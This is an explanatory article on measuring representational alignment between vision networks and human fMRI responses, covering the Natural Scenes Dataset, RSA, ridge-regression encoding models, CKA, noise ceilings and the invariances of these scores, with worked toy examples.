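# Comparing vision networks with brain activity: what representational similarity analysis and linear mappings can show about a model

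## How brain responses and network activations are compared

Artificial vision networks are computer programs that pass an image through a series of layers, each made of many simple arithmetic units, until the last layer gives an output such as the label "dog". Training sets the numbers inside the network automatically, so nobody specifies what each unit is for. The brain's visual system does a similar job, so comparing the two can help show what a network has learned. In the usual experiment, researchers show the same photographs to a network and to people in a brain scanner, record the responses inside both, and compute an alignment score, which measures how similar those responses are.

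*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. Here, a representation is the pattern of responses that a system gives to an image. This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to whether an AI system's goals fit human values. Neuroscientists mostly use alignment scores to decide which network is the best model of the brain, but the scores can also be used to draw inferences about a network. If one of its layers resembles a brain region that responds to objects, perhaps that layer represents objects too. Whether such an inference is sound depends on what goes into the score, starting with the brain scans.

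### From a photograph to a brain response

When a volunteer in a scanner sees a photograph of a dog on a beach, neurons in the visual parts of the brain become active, and the oxygen level of the blood around them changes over the next several seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures that change. The scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and records one value per voxel every second or two. Each value reflects the activity of many thousands of neurons, but only indirectly. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) say that a voxel's response probably mixes neuronal firing with activity below the firing threshold, averaged over space and time. They advise treating the information found in such data as a lower bound on the information in the region.

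The standard data for comparisons with networks come from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which Emily Allen, Kendrick Kay and colleagues published in 2022. According to the team's entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, *Natural Scenes Dataset*, eight people each attended 30 to 40 weekly sessions over a year and saw 9,000 to 10,000 different colour photographs. The scanner had an unusually strong magnet (7 tesla) and recorded activity in voxels 1.8 millimetres across. The photographs, about 73,000 in all, came from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. Each appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, while the volunteer looked at the centre of the screen and pressed a button to report whether the picture had appeared before. The team planned to show each volunteer every picture in their set three times.

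In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), 1,000 photographs were assigned to all eight people and the rest were unique to each person. Researchers therefore tend to fit models to the unique images and test them on the shared ones. *Neurons++* (2026), a system for reconstructing what people saw from their brain activity, still uses this split to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. Only four people finished all 40 sessions, so all eight saw only 515 of the shared images the full three times. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) report in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* that hundreds of projects used NSD within three years of its release, and they call it a de facto benchmark.

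The scanner does not deliver a response to the dog photograph directly. What it delivers, for each voxel, is a continuous signal over a run, which is one unbroken stretch of scanning. An NSD session has twelve runs of five minutes and 750 picture presentations, or trials. The blood response to one picture is still under way when the next appears, so the responses overlap and someone has to pull them apart. The NSD team did this with a method that Prince, Charest and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the accuracy of single-trial fMRI response estimates using GLMsingle*, later released as a general tool. It models the signal $s_v$ of voxel $v$ at time $t$ as a sum of many copies of one curve:

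$$s_v(t) = \sum_k \beta_{vk}\, h_v(t - t_k) + \text{drift} + \text{noise}$$

Here $t_k$ is the moment at which trial $k$ began, and $h_v$ is the typical rise and fall of the blood response in voxel $v$. The "beta", $\beta_{vk}$, is the height of the curve on trial $k$, which is the voxel's estimated response to the picture as a percentage change in signal.

Fitting 750 betas to 2,712 time points per voxel leaves the estimates sensitive to noise, so Prince and colleagues add three improvements. First, they choose the curve $h_v$ for each voxel from a library of 20 shapes. Second, they find time courses shared by voxels that do not respond to the experiment and include them in the model as noise. These account for some of the effect of head motion, breathing and scanner instability. Third, they shrink the betas towards zero by an amount tuned separately for each voxel. They choose the amount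 of shrinkage and the number of noise time courses that make responses to the same image agree best between runs.

Researchers usually rescale each voxel's betas within each session to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, because responses shift between sessions for reasons unrelated to the images. They then average the betas over repeats of the same image, which cancels part of the noise.

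The last step is to choose a brain region. Early visual areas such as V1 respond to edges, contrast and colour. The ventral stream, which runs from there along the underside of the brain, responds to more complex content and includes patches that respond most strongly to scenes or written words. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses a broad parcel of the higher ventral stream, with 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person. Other groups keep only the voxels that respond reliably, which leaves fewer. In both cases, the brain's response to the dog on the beach is now a list of a few thousand numbers, one per voxel.

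### From the same photograph to network activations

Network activations are simpler to obtain than brain responses. For example, in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained a small network for their comparisons. It follows the design of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that vision scientists still use as a reference. The program crops the dog photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and feeds its colour values into the network. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the picture and records how strongly each one responds at each of 55 by 55 positions, which gives 290,400 numbers, called the layer's activations. Four more layers of the same type follow, each working on the output of the one before, and then two layers of 4,096 units that each draw on the whole picture. A final layer turns the result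 into scores for the possible labels.

Researchers freeze the network's weights and save each layer's activations for each image as a list. The dog photograph has one list per layer, just as it has one list per brain region. A frozen network gives the same activations every time it receives the same image, so researchers need to record them only once, and all the measurement noise in an alignment score comes from the brain data.

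### Representational similarity analysis

The lists of brain responses and network activations have different lengths, and there is no given correspondence between their entries. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) began with this problem in *Representational similarity analysis*. Testing a network directly against brain data would require matching its units to voxels, and the same difficulty arises when comparing two people, two species, or fMRI and electrode recordings. They proposed measuring the distances between responses to different stimuli within each system, then comparing those distances across systems. For example, the response to a dog can be closer to the response to a cat than to the response to a truck in both systems, even if they share no units.

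Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps.

1. Choose a distance. The classic choice is one minus the Pearson correlation between the responses to two images. As the Cambridge brain-research unit MRC CBU explains in *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*, it is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. A common alternative is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences voxel by voxel.
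2. Compute the distance for every pair of images and put the results in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so all its content sits in the triangle above the diagonal.
3. Do the same for the network, then correlate the two upper triangles. The result is the RSA score.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Four images produce responses in four voxels and in five network units.

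| Image | Four voxels | Five units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Cat | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 4, 2, 3, 1, 0 |
| Car | 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 2, 4, 3 |
| Truck | 0, 2, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 2 |

The voxel patterns for dog and cat correlate at 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. Four images make six pairs, and the same calculation for all of them, on both sides, gives the two upper triangles:

| Pair | Brain distance | Rank | Network distance | Rank |
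|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Car, truck | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cat, car | 1.0 | 3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Cat, truck | 1.2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dog, truck | 1.4 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Dog, car | 1.6 | 6 | 1.8 | 6 |

The orders agree except that two neighbouring pairs have swapped places. The Spearman correlation between the ranks is 0.94, and the Pearson correlation between the distances is 0.93. Many researchers prefer the Spearman correlation because it does not assume that brain distances and network distances rise in proportion. Neither calculation requires matching voxels to units, or even having equal numbers of them.

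The choice of distance determines whether response strength counts. If all four voxels responded twice as strongly to the truck, the correlation distance between truck and dog would stay at 1.4, since correlation does not depend on the overall strength of a pattern. The squared Euclidean distance would rise from 14 to 42. A researcher who thinks response strength is part of the representation will want the squared Euclidean distance. Noise also pushes measured patterns apart, even when the true ones are identical, and some laboratories use cross-validated distances to correct for that.

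Real studies differ from the toy case mainly in scale. Mehta and Bonner computed RDMs from the 907 NSD images that all eight people saw at least once, which makes 410,871 pairs. They used a separate set of up to 1,000 images per person to choose which network layer to compare with the ventral stream, then computed the reported score only on the 907. Choosing the layer that scored highest on the 907 would have favoured whichever layer happened to fit the noise in the data for those images.

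Researchers tested how fine the labels must be for a network to end up resembling the brain. They trained copies of the same network on more than a million ImageNet photographs, sorted either into the usual 1,000 categories or into 2 to 64 very broad ones. By RSA, networks trained on as few as eight broad classes resembled the human ventral stream at least as closely as the 1,000-class network did. This result depends only on the distances between responses to different images, with no parameters fitted to the brain data.

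### Linear mapping

The other main method does build a bridge from units to voxels, by fitting one. For each voxel, a linear mapping finds a weighted sum of the network's activations that comes as close as possible to the voxel's measured responses. Neuroscientists also call the result an encoding model. Let $X$ be a table with one row per image and one column per activation, and let $y_v$ be the responses of voxel $v$ to the same images. Ridge regression, the most common version, chooses the weights $w_v$ that minimise

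$$\lVert y_v - Xw_v \rVert^2 + \alpha_v \lVert w_v \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\alpha_v$ sets how strongly. The minimum has an exact solution, $w_v = (X^\top X + \alpha_v I)^{-1} X^\top y_v$, so the fit is fast even for thousands of voxels. A layer supplies thousands of activations, while each voxel has at most about 9,000 noisy training responses, so without the penalty much of what the weights fit would be noise.

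A close fit to the training images therefore proves little, so the score is computed on images not used in the fit. Mehta and Bonner also ran this analysis, and their procedure is typical. They first compressed any layer with more than 4,096 activations to that number. For each person, they split the non-shared images into a fitting set (80%) and a validation set (20%), fitted every layer on the fitting set, and chose the layer that predicted best on the validation set. To set $\alpha_v$ for each voxel, they tried 20 values between 100 and 100 million, each time fitting on four fifths of the data and checking on the remaining fifth. They then refitted the chosen layer on all of that person's training images (8,302 to 9,000) and predicted the responses to the shared images. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels.

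Gifford and colleagues instead pooled all the layers of a network, reduced them to 250 principal components, and fitted an ordinary regression without a penalty. They then squared the correlations to get the share of variance explained. Because methods differ in these ways, results from two papers that both report "linear mapping on NSD" may not be comparable.

RSA and linear mapping can give different results even within a single study. In Mehta and Bonner's regressions, the coarsely trained networks only approached the 1,000-class network at eight classes and matched it at 32, whereas under RSA eight classes were enough to match it. This is probably because RSA counts every unit in a layer equally, while a regression can give more weight to the useful activations and less to the rest. The 1,000-class network may contain much information that predicts ventral stream responses, along with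 much that does not.

Testing on held-out images is also limited because they are photographs of the same kind as the training images. When Gifford and colleagues tested their fitted models on noise patterns, gratings and printed words, the predictions were less accurate, even after allowing for measurement noise in the new recordings.

### The noise ceiling

No model can predict random noise, so a perfect model of the brain would still score below 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model could reach on a given set of recordings. For a linear mapping it comes from the repeats. Whatever differs between two presentations of the dog photograph counts as noise, and the variation between images that survives the averaging counts as signal. If $q$ is the ratio of the signal's standard deviation to that of the noise, and each measured response is an average over $n$ repeats,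 then the share of variance that a model could in principle explain is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + 1/n}$$

Gifford and colleagues found values of $q$ from about 0.75 to 2 in and around visual cortex in their recordings with artificial images, which puts the single-trial ceiling between 36% and 80%. Averaging three repeats would raise the lower figure to 63%. If a network's predictions for a voxel with that 63% ceiling correlate with the measured responses at 0.5, they explain 25% of the variance, or 40% of what any model could have explained. Many papers report the second figure, the score divided by the ceiling. Mehta and Bonner instead report raw correlations and use $q$ only to discard unreliable voxels. Their threshold of 0.2 is low, since at that value the image accounts for about 4% of the variance on a single trial.

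For RSA, researchers usually estimate the ceiling on a model's score by correlating each person's RDM with the average RDM of the other volunteers. They assume that a model is unlikely to match a person better than the other volunteers do. This ceiling reflects real differences between individuals as well as noise.

Either version of the ceiling is an estimate that depends on what the researcher treats as noise. In the recordings with artificial images, the volunteers alternated between two tasks and the analysis pooled the responses from both, so it counted any real effect of the task as noise. Gifford and colleagues warn that their figures may understate the signal for that reason. A score close to the ceiling means that the model predicts nearly all of the repeatable part of the responses, but it doesn't show why that part repeats.

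### Information, geometry and mechanism

If a network layer scores close to the ceiling when compared with the ventral stream, one could draw at least three conclusions about the network, each of which needs different evidence.

An information claim is that a layer carries some piece of information, for instance whether the photograph shows an animal. Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because processing can lose information but never add any. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that the retina therefore already holds everything about an image that any later visual area holds. By the same argument, the raw pixels contain all the information about the picture that a network's last layer does. Processing can, however, make information easier to read out. Neuroscientists call information explicit when a simple readout, typically a weighted sum of the responses, can recover it. Object category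 is present in the retina but only becomes explicit in high-level visual cortex. Most interesting information claims are that a layer makes something explicit. Linear mapping tests such claims fairly directly, since a successful fit means that a weighted sum of the layer's activations recovers whatever drives the voxel.

A geometry claim goes further and is about how the layer arranges images, for example that it puts dogs near cats and both far from trucks, as the ventral stream does. RSA addresses this kind of claim. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw nine imaginary arrangements of items from two categories. The categories can be told apart in eight of them, although the arrangements differ a good deal. In one, the categories form two tight clusters, while in another the items of one category are scattered on a ring and those of the other are mixed indistinguishably among them. We can therefore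 infer little about a layer's geometry from the fact that it separates animals from vehicles. We can infer more in the other direction because, as Schütt and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full matrix of distances captures what any linear readout could extract, though only for the images in the experiment.

A mechanism claim is about how the network gets from the image to its output. For example, the network might label a photograph "dog" because certain units in the third layer respond to fur and later layers add up that evidence, in which case smoothing away the fur would change the label. Interpreting a model usually means finding these internal steps, often to predict what the network will do with an image unlike any it was trained on.

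The four-image example shows that networks with different mechanisms can have the same geometry. One network might place the dog near the cat because both have fur, and another because both have four legs. Cars and trucks have neither, so the two networks could produce the same RDM and the same score against the brain. The networks would respond differently to a hairless cat or a furry car seat, but the set contains no such image. RSA also wasn't designed to detect this difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues say measuring alignment is appealing because it lets researchers compare two systems at an abstract level even when they look different at a lower one. Comparing a brain with a computer program requires that abstraction, but it leaves out the lower level, where the mechanism is found.

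## What the two scores measure mathematically

Every alignment score leaves out some details of a representation. We can describe these details exactly by listing the score's invariances, which are the changes we could make to the responses without changing the score. RSA and linear mapping have different invariances, so two systems can be identical by one method and quite different by the other.

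### Changes that leave a score the same

Each image's response can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit or voxel. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole cloud of points leaves every Euclidean distance between them unchanged. Conversely, two clouds with the same Euclidean distances differ at most by these three changes, so a Euclidean RDM determines a representation completely except for them. The main information it leaves out is what single units respond to. A network with one unit for fur and another for wheels can have the same RDM as a network in which both units respond to mixtures of fur and wheels.

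Comparing two representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) by correlation also discards some information about the distances in them. A Pearson correlation stays the same if we multiply all the distances in one matrix by a positive number or add a constant to them. A Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances within each matrix.

Linear mapping is unaffected by a much larger set of changes. Suppose we replace a layer's activations $X$ with $XT$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix. Since $Xw = (XT)(T^{-1}w)$, the regression can still make all the same predictions with different weights. We can therefore stretch the cloud of points in one direction, or skew it, and an unpenalized regression will fit the brain data exactly as well. This holds only for changes to the network's activations, because the voxel responses are the fixed targets of the regression.

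For example, suppose four photographs each show two dogs side by side. Feature $a$ is +1 if the left-hand dog faces right and −1 if it faces left, and $b$ is the same for the right-hand dog. System A has two units, whose responses are $a$ and $b$. The squared distance between two photographs is 4 if one dog faces a different way and 8 if both do. Multiplying the second unit's response by 10 changes the squared distances to 4, 400 or 404, depending on which dogs differ. The RSA score between the original and rescaled systems is only 0.51, but a linear mapping still predicts either system perfectly from the other.

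A hundred copies of the second unit would change the distances in exactly the same way. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that even an exact match of the kind it calls weak alignment does not guarantee a high score on a close relative of RSA, because scaling and duplicating features changes how much each one contributes to the score.

It isn't obvious which invariances a score should have. The scale of a unit may not matter much if the next layer's weights can compensate for it. But Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that batch normalization, a standard rescaling step inside networks, is an invertible linear change that does alter a network's behaviour. A score that is unaffected by all such changes may therefore miss differences that affect behaviour.

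Ridge regression, the usual form of linear mapping, is in between. Along each principal direction of the layer's activations, the penalty multiplies the fit by $s^2/(s^2+\alpha)$, where $s^2$ is the total squared activation in that direction over the training images. With $\alpha = 100$, a direction with $s^2 = 900$ keeps 90% of its contribution, and one with $s^2 = 10$ keeps 9%. Rotating the activations therefore leaves a ridge score unchanged, but stretching them can change it, and information in directions with small activations counts for less.

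### Why high-variance directions dominate RSA

The squared Euclidean distance between two responses is a sum of contributions from the principal components of the responses, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the responses vary along them. Suppose 90% of the variance in a brain region lies along one component, which separates indoor from outdoor scenes, and 10% along a second, which separates photographs with people from those without. Nearly all the variation in the distances then comes from the first component, so a network that represents only whether a scene is indoors or outdoors will have almost the same RDM as the brain region.

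Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that machine-learning researchers often use in place of RSA, makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. It starts from dot products instead of distances. After subtracting each unit's mean over the images, we compute the dot product between the responses to every pair of images and put the results in a table, $K_X = XX^\top$, called a Gram matrix or kernel matrix. With $K_Y$ computed in the same way for the other system, the score is

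$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA multiplies the two tables, called Gram matrices, entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the overall size of each table. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between the two matrices.

CKA and RSA look like different methods and usually give different numbers, but the underlying difference is small. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from the fact that a squared Euclidean distance is a combination of dot products:

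$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Subtracting the mean of every row and every column from the RDM removes the first two terms, because each is constant along a row or a column. This leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix, and the factor of −2 cancels when we compute the angle. Linear CKA is therefore RSA with squared Euclidean distances, this centring step and a cosine in place of the correlation. Without the centring, the cosine can be misleadingly high. Williams gives an example with three images and two-dimensional responses in which the systems are as dissimilar as possible and CKA is 0, while the uncentred score is about 1/3, the lowest it can be for three points in a plane.

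In practice, the two scores often show similarities in the same brain areas. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), which compared brain responses to scenes with vision and language models, repeated its RSA analysis with CKA and found that the two sets of results correlated at 0.91 across brain areas. They still differed systematically, with CKA giving higher scores than RSA in a part of the visual cortex that responds to objects and lower scores in early visual areas. The paper's explanation is that CKA is sensitive to a few dominant components.

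Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how strong that sensitivity is. Take a dataset whose principal components have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ and replace component $k$ with random noise of the same variance. The CKA between the original and the damaged version is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

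CKA squares the variances, so losing the 10% component in the example above lowers it only to 0.99. The angular Procrustes score, which measures the mismatch that remains after rotating one cloud of points as closely as possible onto the other, would fall to 0.71. Cloos and colleagues checked these formulas on electrode recordings from five monkey experiments and found that they fitted well.

They also tested whether the neglected components matter. They started with a synthetic dataset of random numbers, adjusted it step by step to raise its score against the recordings, and tracked what a linear decoder could read from it. In one experiment, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the synthetic data reached a CKA close to 1, a decoder identified the monkey's current task less accurately from them than from the real recordings. The same happened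 with unpenalized regression and, for some penalty sizes, with cross-validated ridge regression. There was also no fixed threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one dataset, but another needed 0.8.

These synthetic datasets came from an optimizer, not a network trained on images, so the experiment shows that a high score can occur even when information is missing, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens. Trained networks do show related effects. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) cites work in which geometry depended on incidental factors, such as the order a network learned its tasks in.

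Linear mapping without a penalty removes the weighting by variance on the network's side, but not on the brain's side. The share of the total variance that a mapping explains is the average share it explains of each of the brain's principal components, weighted by their variance. In the example, a network that predicts only the indoor–outdoor component would explain 90% of the variance. Rescaling every voxel to the same variance prevents a few strongly responding voxels from dominating, but a component that most voxels share will still count for more than one limited to a few.

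### What similar scores imply about decoding

Harvey and colleagues asked what geometric similarity implies about function. They used linear decoding as a stand-in for function, reasoning that the next layer or brain region can readily use whatever a weighted sum can extract.

Suppose we assign each image a target value, such as +1 for animals and −1 for everything else, and collect these values in a vector $z$. For each system, we find the weighted sum of responses that best matches the target, subject to a penalty. To compare these two readouts, we multiply their outputs for each image and add up the products. The result for one target is $z^\top K_X K_Y z$, where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are Gram matrices adjusted for the penalty. If we average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated between images and have the same variance, the result is proportional to $\operatorname{Tr}(K_X K_Y)$,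 the numerator of CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between the two systems' best linear readouts, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

CKA corresponds to a penalty on the size of the readout's weights. If we instead penalize the size of its output, the same calculation gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which stays the same under any invertible linear change to either system. A mixture of the two penalties includes ridge regression as a special case. The invariances of a score therefore amount to an assumption about readouts. Variance should affect the score only if large weights are difficult to achieve, as they might be for a neuron that needs strong synapses, because that makes weak signals hard to use.

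The average is over all possible targets, though, and most are strange. For example, a random target can give completely different values to two nearly identical photographs of a dog. Harvey and colleagues show how to change the distribution of targets and how to calculate the agreement for the best and worst single targets, but standard CKA does neither. A researcher who wants to know whether both systems can separate animals from vehicles would do better to test that directly.

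The theorem also doesn't make all geometric scores interchangeable. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalized representations is small, their readouts must be similar on average. The reverse holds only if the two Gram matrices differ along few dimensions. When both matrices have a trace of 1, the squared Procrustes distance can be at most 2. If the readouts' mean squared difference is 0.02 and the matrices differ along effectively 2 dimensions, the squared distance is at most 0.2. With 50 dimensions, it could be as large as 1, because many small differences in shape can add up to a large distance while hardly affecting the average readout. Cloos and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they optimized pairs of scores together on monkey recordings. A high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

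### A relation that the correlation between RDMs misses

The photographs of two dogs also show how RSA can miss non-linear structure. System A, as before, responds to each photograph with $(a, b)$. System B responds with $(a, b, 0.5ab)$, so its third unit gives +0.5 when the dogs face the same way and −0.5 when they don't.

| Photographs that differ in | Number of pairs | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B |
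|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Both dogs | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Each RDM contains only two values, and the larger one is in the same places in both, so the RSA score is exactly 1. Yet only B has a linear readout for whether the dogs face the same way. In A, the four photographs are the corners of a square, and the two in which the dogs face the same way are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A still contains the information, since $a$ and $b$ determine whether the dogs face the same way, but extracting it takes a non-linear step that is already built into B.

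Linear mapping detects this difference in only one direction. B predicts A perfectly because it contains both of A's units. A predicts B's first two units perfectly but cannot predict the third, because $ab$ is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $b$ over the four photographs and the best weights are therefore zero. If A is the network and B is the brain region, the mapping will fail for any voxel that responds only to whether the dogs face the same way. If B is the network and A is the brain region, both RSA and linear mapping will give perfect scores, even though the network makes a relation explicit that the brain region does not. A perfect score in the usual direction, from network to brain, is therefore no evidence that the network represents only what the brain region represents.

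This is consistent with the earlier point, from *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, that the full matrix of distances captures what any linear readout could extract. B's matrix reveals the third dimension, because four points with squared distances of 5 and 8 in this arrangement don't fit in a plane. The information disappears only when we correlate the two matrices, because B's squared distances are 0.75 times A's plus 2, and neither the multiplication nor the addition changes a Pearson correlation.

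CKA is 0.985 for these two systems, so it reflects the difference only slightly. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, the readouts agree well on average over random targets, but their agreement is zero for the one target of whether the dogs face the same way.

The RSA score also depends on how strongly the third unit responds, which does not affect what a linear readout can extract. If its response were $1.5ab$ instead of $0.5ab$, the squared distances in B would be 13 for photographs that differ in one dog and 8 for those that differ in both. The order of the distances would reverse, and the RSA score would go from 1 to −1. Real RDMs contain thousands of different distances, so a complete reversal is unlikely, but differences in response strength can still raise or lower a real score.

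### How noise inflates distances

Researchers accept a score that is unaffected by added constants because noise adds a constant to the measured squared distances. A squared distance can't be negative, so errors in the measured responses inflate it on average instead of cancelling. If we average the responses over $M$ runs and then compute the squared distance per voxel, its expected value is the true distance plus $\sigma^2/M$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the difference between the two responses (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020, *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*).

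Cross-validated distances remove this bias by never multiplying a measurement by itself. Let $\hat\delta_m$ be the difference between the responses to two images in run $m$, measured over $P$ voxels. The cross-validated squared distance is

$$\tilde d = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m \neq n} \frac{\hat\delta_m \cdot \hat\delta_n}{P}$$

For example, suppose two images produce the same true response in each of two voxels. The measured differences between the images are 0.3 and −0.2 in the first run, and −0.1 and 0.4 in the second. The ordinary method averages the runs, which gives a difference of 0.1 in both voxels and a mean squared distance of 0.01. The cross-validated method multiplies each voxel's difference in the first run by its difference in the second, which gives −0.03 and −0.08, with a mean of −0.055. The method needs negative distances like this one to offset the positive errors. Noise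 in one run is unrelated to noise in another, so over many pairs the errors cancel and the average distance for identical responses is zero.

Cross-validation makes the estimates less precise, because there are fewer products to average. With $M$ runs, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise rises by a factor of $M/(M-1)$, which is 2 for two runs and 1.5 for three. Cross-validation is useful when the bias differs between pairs of images, as it does if some images have fewer repeats or if the noise is correlated between images that appeared close together in time. If the bias were the same for every pair, the loss of precision would not be worthwhile, because the Pearson correlation already removes a constant. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours in the sequence, and compared two models,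 neither of which was correct. The model that grouped neighbouring conditions scored higher in 76.8% of simulations with ordinary distances and a Pearson correlation, but in only half of them with cross-validated distances and a cosine.

Removing the bias also gives the distances a meaningful zero, so there is no longer a reason to discard an added constant. However, this helps only slightly with the two dogs, since the cosine between the RDMs of A and B is 0.994.

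CKA has a matching problem. The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each response's dot product with itself, in which noise multiplies noise. When there are many more voxels or units than images, the diagonal dominates the matrix, and any two matrices with large diagonals look alike. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for the CKA between two tables of unrelated random numbers, with $N$ images and $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns, which simplifies to

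$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}$$

If the voxel responses and the network's activations were all random numbers, standard CKA would be 0.86 for 907 images, 8,000 voxels and a layer of 4,096 units. With the 290,400 activations of AlexNet's first layer, it would be 0.95, so the first layer would look more brain-like than a later one only because it is larger. The activations of real networks are correlated, which lowers these figures, but the effect is still large in real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two vision networks with fMRI responses to 720 images of objects, and with recordings of the magnetic fields outside the head (MEG) for 1,854 images. They then shuffled the brain data so that the responses no longer matched the images. Standard CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG.

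The correction, debiased CKA, removes the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. In the same tests it gave about zero for random and shuffled data, a small positive score for the correctly matched fMRI data, and nothing for MEG. It assumes that noise is independent between images. If two images share noise because they appeared in the same run, some of that noise will also be in the off-diagonal entries, where it remains after the diagonal is removed.

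### What averaging neurons into voxels does to the geometry

Even a noiseless scanner would distort the responses in another way, because each voxel averages over many neurons. Suppose one image activates half the neurons in a voxel and a second image activates the other half equally strongly. The two responses share no active neurons, but the voxel's average is the same for both. A third image that activates all the neurons just as strongly would raise the average. Averaging therefore preserves differences in overall activity and cancels most of the others.

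Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, derived a formula for this in 2024. They model each voxel as a weighted sum of all $N$ neurons in a region, with random, independent weights $w$. For two neural responses $x$ and $y$, the expected squared distance per voxel is

$$\operatorname{Var}[w]\,\lVert y-x\rVert^2 + \operatorname{E}[w]^2\Big(\sum_j y_j - \sum_j x_j\Big)^2$$

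The first term is the true neural distance times a constant, which leaves relative distances unchanged. The second depends only on the difference in total activity, and it disappears only if the weights average to zero or all images produce the same total. Voxel weights are never negative, so their average is positive. If their standard deviation equals their mean, the formula implies that the population-mean dimension (the direction in which all neurons become more active together) is stretched by a factor of $\sqrt{1+N}$ relative to every other direction. For the 1,024 neurons in the simulations, the factor would be about 32. In real brains it is probably smaller than the number of neurons suggests, because neighbouring neurons tend to respond alike and so cancel less.

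The remedy is to subtract the mean over voxels from each response before computing squared distances. The expected result is then proportional to the true neural distance in every direction. Differences in the population mean still affect the distances, because each neuron contributes a different amount to different voxels, so a rise in overall activity leaves a pattern across voxels even after the subtraction. In the simulations, distances from as few as 50 voxels correlated highly with the true ones after this step and poorly without it.

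The correlation distance already includes this subtraction. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte argue that this is why an earlier comparison of 92 object images found such similar RDMs in human fMRI and in recordings from single monkey neurons. But the correlation distance also divides each response by its strength, which made the distances less accurate in their simulations. If two images hardly activate a region, their responses are mostly noise, so their correlation is near 0 and their distance is near 1, even though no decoder could tell them apart. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte recommend subtracting the mean without rescaling, and cross-validating to deal with noise.

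All of this assumes that voxels sample neurons at random, but in many brain areas neurons are arranged spatially by what they respond to. In V1, neurons that prefer different edge orientations alternate over very short distances, while the map of positions in the visual field extends across the whole area. Averaging therefore removes much of the information about orientation but little about position, and subtracting the mean cannot correct this. A network layer that represents both equally well would then look less like V1 than it should. One solution is to average the network's activations in a similar way before the comparison. The range of averaging is unknown, so researchers have to fit it, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends fitting it on some people and images and testing on others.

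Overall activity can matter, for example when a region responds most strongly to faces, but RSA normally leaves out where the responses are located in the space, since shifting them all equally changes no distances. In the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session, JohnMark Taylor and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte presented framed RSA, which adds two artificial responses before computing distances: one that is zero everywhere and one that has the same value in every voxel or unit. The distances to these fixed points record how strong each response is and how much of it is shared by all voxels. Taylor and Kriegeskorte reported that this made it easier to identify which brain region or network layer a set of responses came from, using NSD for the brain regions.

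### Methods for non-linear structure

None of these corrections deals with information that is present in a system but not linearly readable. The most direct approach is to allow a non-linear mapping. If we give the regression the product of A's two units as an extra input, A predicts all of B perfectly. This soon becomes unmanageable for a real layer, because 4,096 units have about 8.4 million products of two different units, while NSD provides at most 10,000 images per person. A small neural network could learn the mapping instead, but a great many functions would still fit the training images about equally well.

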